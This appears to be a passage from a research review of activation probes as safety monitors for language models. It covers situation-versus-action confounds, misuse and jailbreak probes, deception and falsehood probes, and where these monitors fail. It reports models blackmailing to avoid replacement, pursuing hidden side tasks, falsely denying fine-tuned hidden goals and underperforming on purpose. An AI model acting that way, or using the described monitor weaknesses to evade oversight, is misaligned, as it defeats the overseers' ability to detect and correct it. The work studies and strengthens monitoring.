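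A difference in scores after that point doesn't show that the scores reflect the coming action, either. If one version adds an email saying that the replacement has been cancelled, the "desperate" score may fall because of the email. Researchers would need to compare cases in which the model reads similar news but acts differently.

### Steering with "cats"

The effect of steering on blackmail doesn't by itself show that emotion directions capture what leads to the act. Fomin and colleagues compared these directions with learned directions for unrelated topics, including cats, weather, sports and geography, and found that the comparison weakened the evidence for an effect specific to emotion. If steering with "cats" also changes how often a model blackmails someone, some of the effect of "desperate" may come from disturbing the model's computation, regardless of what the direction means.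 Anthropic's result in Claude is harder to explain this way because "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects, but a comparison with unrelated directions would still be the better test.

Random directions are a weaker control than unrelated learned ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares directions of equal length for steering models towards simple word tasks. In a Qwen model, the intended direction had a normalised effect of 0.544, but three structured comparison directions had larger effects, from 0.612 to 0.665. A random direction had an effect of only 0.175, so with that control alone, the intended direction's effect would have looked specific. The effect was specific in a Llama model, where the intended direction had an effect of 0.824 and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.085.

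Some steering effects pass strict controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that steering increased the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124 across 109 settings. The increase was near zero for other directions of the same length, directions computed from shuffled labels, and directions that disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts to the same degree.

Even if steering along a direction has a specific effect, that doesn't make the direction a good monitor. Steering shows what happens when researchers raise or lower the value along the direction, but a monitor works only if that value differs, without intervention, between cases that end in harm and cases that don't.

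### Comparing attempts at the same problem

A direct way to remove the influence of the situation is to compare only cases that share it. Researchers who predict whether a model will succeed can do this by having it attempt the same problem many times. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the usual "pooled" AUROC into two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

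Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs where both attempts are at the same problem. In the example of risky and ordinary situations, λ is 2,075 / 9,775, or 21%, and the between-situation AUROC is 7,600 / 7,700, or about 0.99. When a data set has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, so the pooled AUROC does not measure ranking within a problem.

Bulut tested a probe for mathematical reasoning using 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 problems. The probe predicted success from activations only four tokens into the reasoning, with a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to a published result of 0.84. But its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, about chance, on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, so it had apparently learned to recognise hard problems rather than to predict which attempts would succeed.

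The result at four tokens is partly inevitable, because attempts that begin with the same four tokens have identical activations there. But the probe was still at chance at every later point tested, up to 512 tokens. A probe trained on many problems at once might also learn difficulty, the strongest cue, and miss a weaker sign of how an attempt is going. To address this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation before training a new probe, but its AUROC never exceeded 0.556. A separate analysis found a strong signal in three problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of these, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

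### Difficult tasks and failing runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar analysis of agents, mostly on coding tasks. The table shows results for about 80,000 runs (single attempts at a task) by three Llama 3 models. The predictors in the first four rows use the transcript so far, and the one in the last row uses only how often the same model fails at that task.

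| Predictor of failure | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, after 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Transcript, after 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Transcript, after 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Transcript, after 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate for the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The predictor with the best pooled score uses no information from the run itself. In these data sets, fewer than 0.07% of the pairs of runs compared in the pooled AUROC come from the same model and task. If a predictor improved from chance to perfect at distinguishing the runs in those pairs, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004.

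The researchers used recorded runs of Laguna-XS.2 (the model that Silva and colleagues probed for future code) and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to test whether activations contain information beyond what the transcript predictors had captured. Each model had attempted each of 500 software tasks ten times. The researchers read activations from four layers at the last token after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, and trained linear probes on them to predict whether the run would fail. They tested each probe on tasks absent from its training data.

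Within a task, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one probe, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen, was distinguishable from chance after correction for the number of tests. The Laguna data could rule out an AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a small effect such as 0.53. The method worked, since a feature that encoded the outcome gave an AUROC of 1.000. Probes could also identify which repository the agent was working on from the activations, with an AUROC of up to 1.00. Like the Llama probes that recognised the domain, they detected the situation far better than the outcome.

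However, failure is a distant target. After three turns, an agent may not yet have done anything that determines whether it will succeed, so there may be little for a probe to detect. Results from the transcript predictors support this explanation. Among runs of at least ten turns, their within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

A probe that reads only the situation can still help with decisions about the situation, such as which tasks to attempt. With a budget of 2 million tokens, Qwen solved 162 tasks when a policy chose them by estimated difficulty, and 53 when it attempted them in turn. By contrast, in simulations with Laguna's runs, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

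### What counts as the same situation

Until repeated attempts at a prompt diverge, comparing them can't distinguish a probe that reads the situation from one that reads the coming action. At the end of the prompt, the activations are the same in every attempt, so every probe has a within-prompt AUROC of exactly 0.5. If the model then does something harmful in 30% of attempts, a probe at this point can read at most that 30% tendency.

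Gao pointed out that no probe has information beyond the input, so extra information can't be what distinguishes a probe that reads the coming action from one that reads the situation. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) asks instead how the model organises and uses the information in its input. In practice, the distinction depends on which inputs a probe scores similarly. A probe for a coming action should separate inputs that look similar but lead to different actions, which researchers can test with matched pairs. It should also give similar scores to inputs that look different but lead to the same action, and researchers can test this by applying the probe to new scenarios. Mishra and colleagues go further by holding the whole input fixed and comparing two models, one of which refuses a request that the other accepts.

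*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) shows how much matched pairs can change a result, though its probes were meant to detect harmful requests, not a model's later actions. Probes trained on broad sets of harmful and harmless requests had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on similar data in five models. The AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs in which a harmful request and a legitimate one shared a topic. The probes had learned to detect something closer to a dangerous topic than a harmful request, and at thresholds set on the broad data, they blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests in the pairs.

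New probes trained on the matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 in the three models that Schwarz tested this way. The activations contained the distinction, but the original probes could fit their training data without learning it. Much of the distinction was also present in the text, since a word-frequency classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955.

Sion found that a probe making a yes-or-no prediction for each member of a matched pair can get both right by luck up to half the time, because a probe that always gives the two members opposite answers gets either both right or both wrong. Sion had planned to use a threshold of 25%, the rate expected if the two guesses were independent, but dropped it before collecting the main data.

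### Would a more specific target have worked?

One reply to Fomin and colleagues is that their targets were too broad or indirect. The Qwen direction came from a difference between networks and the Gemma directions from emotions, and neither used labels for what the model would do next. The failure of these directions doesn't show that a probe for a specific action would fail, and the overwrite probe, which also worked on new repositories, is some evidence that such a probe can succeed. This reply is weaker against the Llama result, because those probes did target future behaviour.

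Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) report evidence for the reply in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*. They stopped four reasoning models after each sentence, sampled ten continuations, and recorded how often a behaviour followed, such as complying with a harmful request. Linear probes trained on these frequencies predicted with 64% to 91% accuracy whether the behaviour was more likely than not. Probes trained only on finished answers, in which the behaviour had already occurred, were considerably worse at predicting it from earlier reasoning. Both kinds of probe targeted the same behaviours, so the improvement came from labelling what would happen next rather than from choosing a narrower category.

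The accuracy figures combine many prompts, so they may partly reflect differences between situations. A second experiment controls for this. The model wrote several candidates for its next sentence, and a non-linear probe selected the one with the highest or lowest predicted chance of the behaviour. The candidates all followed the same text, so a probe that read only the prompt would have scored them equally, and its selections would have had no systematic effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B chose the short-sighted option in questions about rewards 46% of the time without selection, and 5% or 89% with it, depending on the direction of selection. The effect was sometimes much smaller. Qwen3-14B followed instructions planted in its input 79% of the time without selection, and 73% or 88% with it.

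These probes therefore distinguish between continuations of the same prompt. They may do so by reading the candidate sentence, which can already lean towards one option, and a text classifier might choose equally well. Kortukov and colleagues did not compare the probes with such a classifier.

The reply is right that the three negative results don't rule out probing for specific actions, but a probe trained on a specific action can still read the situation instead. Even the overwrite probe may partly recognise situations, because Sarfati's matched pairs came from different episodes. A stricter test would restart the coding agent many times from each chosen point in a transcript and keep only the points from which it sometimes overwrites a file and sometimes doesn't. It would then compare the probe's scores only among calls that started from the same point. This would work only when the model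 writes some reasoning before the call, because otherwise the activations at the marker would be identical across restarts.

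## Broad categories: high-stakes conversations and deception

A probe for one kind of act can detect only that act. The overwrite probe would probably miss a coding agent sending a password to a stranger. Someone would have to foresee that danger, collect examples of it and train another probe. The main argument for a broad target is that one label can cover acts nobody thought to list. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) warn that monitors for separately chosen concepts will have blind spots wherever their designers overlook a risk. They tested a very broad target, whether a conversation is "high-stakes".

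### One label for anything that could cause serious harm

A conversation is high-stakes if its text indicates that the model's words or actions could have serious real-world consequences. Medical and investment advice are typical examples. Stakes are a property of the situation, so it is not a flaw if this probe responds to the situation.

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using only artificial examples. GPT-4o generated situations and wrote user messages for each, in various tones, lengths and languages. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded messages that GPT-4o rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. They also removed messages that a simple classifier could label from a few telltale words.

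The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six other data sets, which included medical records, requests to software tools and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters did about as well as the probes when used as monitors, but they needed roughly a million times as much computation, because a probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

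This is good evidence that a broad label can transfer to unfamiliar data, though the test was easier than real use. GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, so a probe could succeed by learning how GPT-4o labels high stakes, although people who checked samples mostly agreed with its labels. The researchers again discarded the ambiguous cases, where a vague category causes the most trouble.

The probes are also weaker at low false-alarm rates than the AUROC suggests. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model 55%. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 and raise 999 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a language model. With one 8-billion-parameter monitor, checking only the 40% of conversations the probe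 was least certain about worked as well as checking all of them.

Single words caused some of the probe's mistakes. It rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous request, as did placing the request after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona.

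Adding 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used improved it considerably, and adding more made it outperform the best prompted language model. The artificial data still helped when 256 real conversations were available. A broad probe can therefore be a starting point for a more specialised one.

### Misuse probes in deployed systems

AI companies have begun to build broad probes into their defences. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used linear probes to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Anthropic's later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), combines linear probes with external classifiers.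 A first-stage alarm leads to a closer check instead of a refusal, so more false alarms are acceptable at that stage.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind drew on their findings when it deployed misuse probes in Gemini. The researchers trained most of the probes without long prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, on conversations that gradually became malicious, and on attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. The table gives error rates as percentages.

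| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long prompts | Gradual attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

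Averaging explains the first failure. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 10, and each of the 900,000 tokens of ordinary code around it scores −1. The average is −0.999, compared with −1 without the request. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but over so many tokens the request can still have little effect on the score. The rolling version computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the length of the prompt matters much less.

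All four probes have the same target, so the failures on long prompts aren't evidence that the target is too broad. The failures on disguised attacks might be, since every probe missed more than a third of them, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed a fifth. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts that the rolling probe was uncertain about gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide.

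The span of text that a label covers also matters. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam-501B, a model from their company, Reflection AI. They divided conversations with AI agents into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model labelled each chunk by working through a fixed set of questions about the company's policy on cyber misuse.

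The researchers then trained two probes of the same design, one on the chunk labels and the other on a single label for each conversation. The scores below are a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%, and random guessing still scores 0.5.

| Task | Trained on chunk labels | Trained on conversation labels |
|---|---|---|
| Find harmful requests | 0.900 | 0.641 |
| Find harmful help from the model | 0.863 | 0.614 |
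| Recognise conversations that contain harm | 0.947 | 0.958 |

A probe for "cyber misuse" trained on whole conversations detected that something harmful had happened but was poor at finding where. If the goal is to interrupt the model at the right moment, labelling shorter passages for cyber misuse may help more than choosing a narrower category.

Alfano and colleagues set their final probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor that used the language model Kimi K3. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8% against 7.2%), which accounts for part of the gap. The two were close on whole conversations, at 94.1% and 92.6%, so the probe's main advantage is in locating the harm within a conversation.

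The probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful conversations, but only 0.8% of chunks in conversations with no harmful chunk. It may be responding partly to the conversation as a whole, but many of the chunks behind these false alarms appeared harmful when the researchers inspected them.

These probes do not cover every unlisted danger. Alfano and colleagues expect a probe that detects help with biological weapons to need its own policy, training data and tests. Even the cyber-misuse probe performed unevenly within its own area. At a stricter threshold, it caught 92.1% of harmful conversations from the artificial data but 72.7% of those from deployed systems, although it was trained on both.

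### When a direction transfers

A linear probe trained in one context will work in another only if the network represents the target similarly in both. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) make this precise in *How are linear representations learned?* with an example of red and blue shapes. Subtracting the mean activation for red circles from the mean for red squares gives a shape direction, u_red. Doing the same for the blue shapes gives u_blue. The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

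If a researcher trains a shape probe on the red examples, using u_red as its direction, its error rate on the blue ones is approximately

error ≈ Φ(−α × ‖u_blue‖ / (2σ))

Here ‖u_blue‖ is the distance between the mean activations of the blue squares and the blue circles, σ is the standard deviation of the blue activations along the probe's direction, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula holds because the two blue means are only α × ‖u_blue‖ apart along the probe's direction, with the boundary halfway between them, and the probe makes an error when random variation puts an example on the wrong side of the boundary.

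Suppose the two blue means are four standard deviations apart, so ‖u_blue‖ / (2σ) is 2.

| Abstraction score | Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Φ(−1.8) = 3.6% | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | Φ(−0.4) = 34.5% | 0.71 |

For a broad safety probe, "high-stakes or not" takes the place of shape, and "medical or financial" takes the place of colour. The score alone doesn't predict the error, because a low score adds little error if the classes are far enough apart. The formula also assumes that scores along the probe's direction are roughly normal and that the boundary is at the midpoint for the new context. A deployed probe usually keeps its old threshold, so it may make more errors than the formula predicts even if its AUROC is excellent.

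To see what lowers the score, we can split the shape difference into a part s that is the same for both colours and a part m that reverses with colour. Then u_red = s + m and u_blue = s − m. If s and m are perpendicular,

α = (‖s‖² − ‖m‖²) / (‖s‖² + ‖m‖²)

The part m encodes the XOR of shape and colour. In Othello-GPT, the direction for disc colour reverses with every turn, so s is zero and α is −1.

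Yang and colleagues consider two contexts, but the same reasoning suggests why varied training data help. Suppose α is 0.2 between any two contexts, and the parts of the directions specific to each context are equally large and perpendicular to one another. A probe that averages the directions from k contexts has this cosine with the direction in a new context:

α / √(α + (1 − α)/k)

With the same separation as before, the error falls from 34% with one training context to 22% with ten, because the specific parts partly cancel. Adding more contexts can't bring it below 19%. Getting below that would require a more flexible probe or separate probes for different contexts.

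Yang and colleagues derived how the abstraction score changes during training in simplified networks, and predicted that common non-linear operations tend to lower it. They tested this in Google's Gemma 4 by removing one such operation just before the layer they probed. The score rose for all 18 language contrasts they tried, such as English versus Spanish, and probe transfer improved or stayed the same for 17. The average gain was only about 1 percentage point. They did not measure the score for high stakes or deception.

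### Two thousand deception probes

Deception is a good test of a broad target because white lies, forged documents and strategic silences have little in common on the surface. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a method introduced by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They gave Google's Gemma 2 9B a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling it to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. They then inserted the same factual statement as its reply and trained a linear probe to detect which prompt the model had received. The probe did not read the last five tokens, so it couldn't just check whether the statement was true.

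The researchers trained 2,000 probes, varying the prompt, layer, factual statements and choice of tokens. The wording of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt explained 71.0%.

This result is somewhat expected, because the training labels record which of two prompts the model received. Changing the prompts therefore changes what the probe is trained to detect, while changing the layer or the statements changes only how the researcher looks for it. The percentages also depend on how widely each factor varied, and the Gemma experiment included only three layers.

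Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, regardless of the subject. A probe might also detect something else that differs between the prompts, such as playing a dishonest character. The standard probe, trained with a general instruction to be honest or deceptive, often flagged harmless fiction.

The researchers therefore wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and forgery, and compared the resulting probes on ten data sets.

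| Probe | How the researchers chose it | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fixed in advance | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | On 150 separate examples from three data sets | 0.721 |
| Best typed probe for each data set | On the test results themselves | 0.797 |

The best single probe scored 0.032 higher than the standard one, while choosing a typed probe for each data set gave a gain of 0.108. The researchers made that choice in hindsight, by running every typed probe on each data set and reporting the highest score. Someone deploying a monitor could not do this without labelled examples of the deception that will occur in deployment.

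Choosing the highest score also inflates the result. Suppose 16 probes are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 16 will, on average, be about 0.05 above their true AUROC. The inflation is probably smaller in practice because all the probes score the same examples and so share some of the error.

Some of the advantage is real, because the typed probe that ranked first on half of a data set also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. However, choosing that probe still requires labelled examples from the same data set.

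In a further test, the researchers matched each probe to a type of deception in advance. For each of the 16 types, they created artificial scenarios in which they told the model either to practise that type of deception or not to. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 types and ranked among the top three typed probes for 8. If the ranking were random, we would expect it to be in the top three for only 3 types. Knowing the type of deception therefore helps, at least when the deception comes from an instruction, as it did in training. But for evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many other probes also scored highly, so part of what the probes detect is common to several types.

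The probes' scores for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85. The 16 types of deception fell into four groups, one of which contained only counterfeiting. A list of types that makes sense to people may therefore divide deception more finely than the model does.

One example suggests that the standard direction can point the wrong way. On questions from MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance, while the probe for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. In one scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and the standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. A negative abstraction score between ordinary lies and lies told in such a role would produce this reversal.

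The activations contained enough information to separate the classes in most of the data sets, since probes trained and tested on the same data set reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. These probes may have used cues specific to each data set, but their success leaves open whether broader training data would also improve a single probe.

### One broad target, much more data

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Telling FIBS*. They targeted "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. This category is somewhat narrower than deception because it excludes misleading truths, but it doesn't require an intention to deceive or distinguish between types of lie.

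The data set contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most of the training transcripts, the context shows what is true. About three quarters come from existing data sets, with an added question about the model's previous answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label depends on whether the model's last reply is false.

| Previous answer | Last reply | Is the last reply false? |
|---|---|---|
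| True | "Yes" | No |
| True | "No" | Yes |
| False | "Yes" | Yes |
| False | "No" | No |

This is the XOR arrangement again, and it provides matched controls for two obvious shortcuts. If the four cases are equally common, a probe that recognises only an earlier lie, or only the word "yes", does no better than chance. To do better, it has to detect whether the last reply fits what came before.

The researchers compared four kinds of probe. The simplest kind combined linear probes from several layers, and the most flexible was a small transformer that could compare activations across tokens and layers. They tested the probes on agents in two unfamiliar environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some episodes, the agent had a hidden side task the user had not asked for. The probes had to distinguish steps taken after the agent began this task from earlier steps and from those in honest episodes.

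The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena. The best text monitors given the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where one probe on the agent Qwen3.5-397B detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a Kimi K3 monitor did.

Performance in SHADE-Arena was still improving when the researchers had used all their training data. Making the probes more flexible had a less consistent effect. On most of the larger models, the four kinds of probe had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the two most flexible probes had an AUROC of 0.98 and the linear probe had 0.89.

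These results weaken the case against a universal detector. Natarajan and colleagues trained each probe on one pair of prompts and a small set of facts, so their single probes may have failed because the training data were too narrow. But the two studies used different models, targets and tests, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the data.

### What the falsehood probe detects

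The probe detects false statements, but the agents in these environments take actions, so the researchers inserted a question after each step and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". In SHADE-Arena, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. In BashArena, that question caused false alarms in long episodes, so they asked about "a hidden side task" instead. The probe still detected false statements in general, while the question determined which behavior it checked. Such a monitor can check for a different behavior without retraining, though someone still has to think of the right question.

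The probe may also be detecting which reply the model was more likely to give. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a simpler method, called self-report, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the admitting and denying replies. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probes beat self-report in both agent environments. In other tests, the two methods performed about equally well.

One of those tests used models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probe had to distinguish a model's false denials of its own goal from its honest denials of goals it did not have. The same denial may be a lie from one model and true from another, so the text alone is not enough to tell them apart. Across eight models, the median AUROC was 0.908 for the most flexible probe and 0.913 for self-report. Both methods may draw on the same information inside the model.

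Because each model was fine-tuned only on its own goal, a probe could also respond to a topic that fine-tuning had changed, without detecting a belief that the denial is false. A separate test avoids this problem by comparing honest and dishonest answers to the same question. The researchers selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to push it towards another answer. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the most flexible probe was almost perfect, but so was self-report.

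It can be hard to determine what a model believes. One fine-tuned model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. The probe detected its false denials of this goal to business customers with an AUROC of 0.997. When the model denied the goal to free users, the AUROC fell to 0.75. At a threshold with 2% false alarms, the probe detected only 2% of these denials, so an auditor who tested only the free version would almost always have missed the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may believe it has no such goal in its role with free users.

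The researchers offer a similar explanation for another model, which was trained to underperform at mathematics. The probe's AUROC on this model was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Perhaps the model did not believe it had the goal until it saw the example. Explaining the probe's failures this way requires evidence about the model's beliefs that doesn't come from the probe. The researchers looked for it with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

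### Narrow labels from few examples

Instead of one broad detector, developers can train a set of narrow ones, but the usual objection is that examples of any particular rare act are scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, first presented at a workshop in 2025, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested how much this scarcity matters by training probes with as few as one positive example. They trained probes for spam in Gemma 2 9B and, using the MASK questions, for dishonesty in Llama 3.3 70B.

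Negative examples are usually plentiful, so the researchers compared training on all of them with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit almost disappeared. They also had a language model write variations on the real spam messages. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real messages, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the language model's style.

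This partly answers the objection, because a developer who has seen an act a few times can train a useful probe for it without waiting for hundreds of cases. But spam is an easy concept, ordinary negatives can't replace matched controls, and the extra negatives helped less on unfamiliar data. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, using all the negatives with 1 to 10 positives raised the AUROC by only 0.012 and slightly lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

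Developers can produce positive examples of some acts by provoking models into them. Alfano and colleagues used an automated attacker to make Beam and other models assist with cyber misuse in simulated environments, and the resulting probe mostly generalized to real software environments within the same collection of scenarios. But developers can't deliberately provoke an act that nobody has thought of, so they have no positive examples of it, and only a probe with a broader target has a chance of detecting it.
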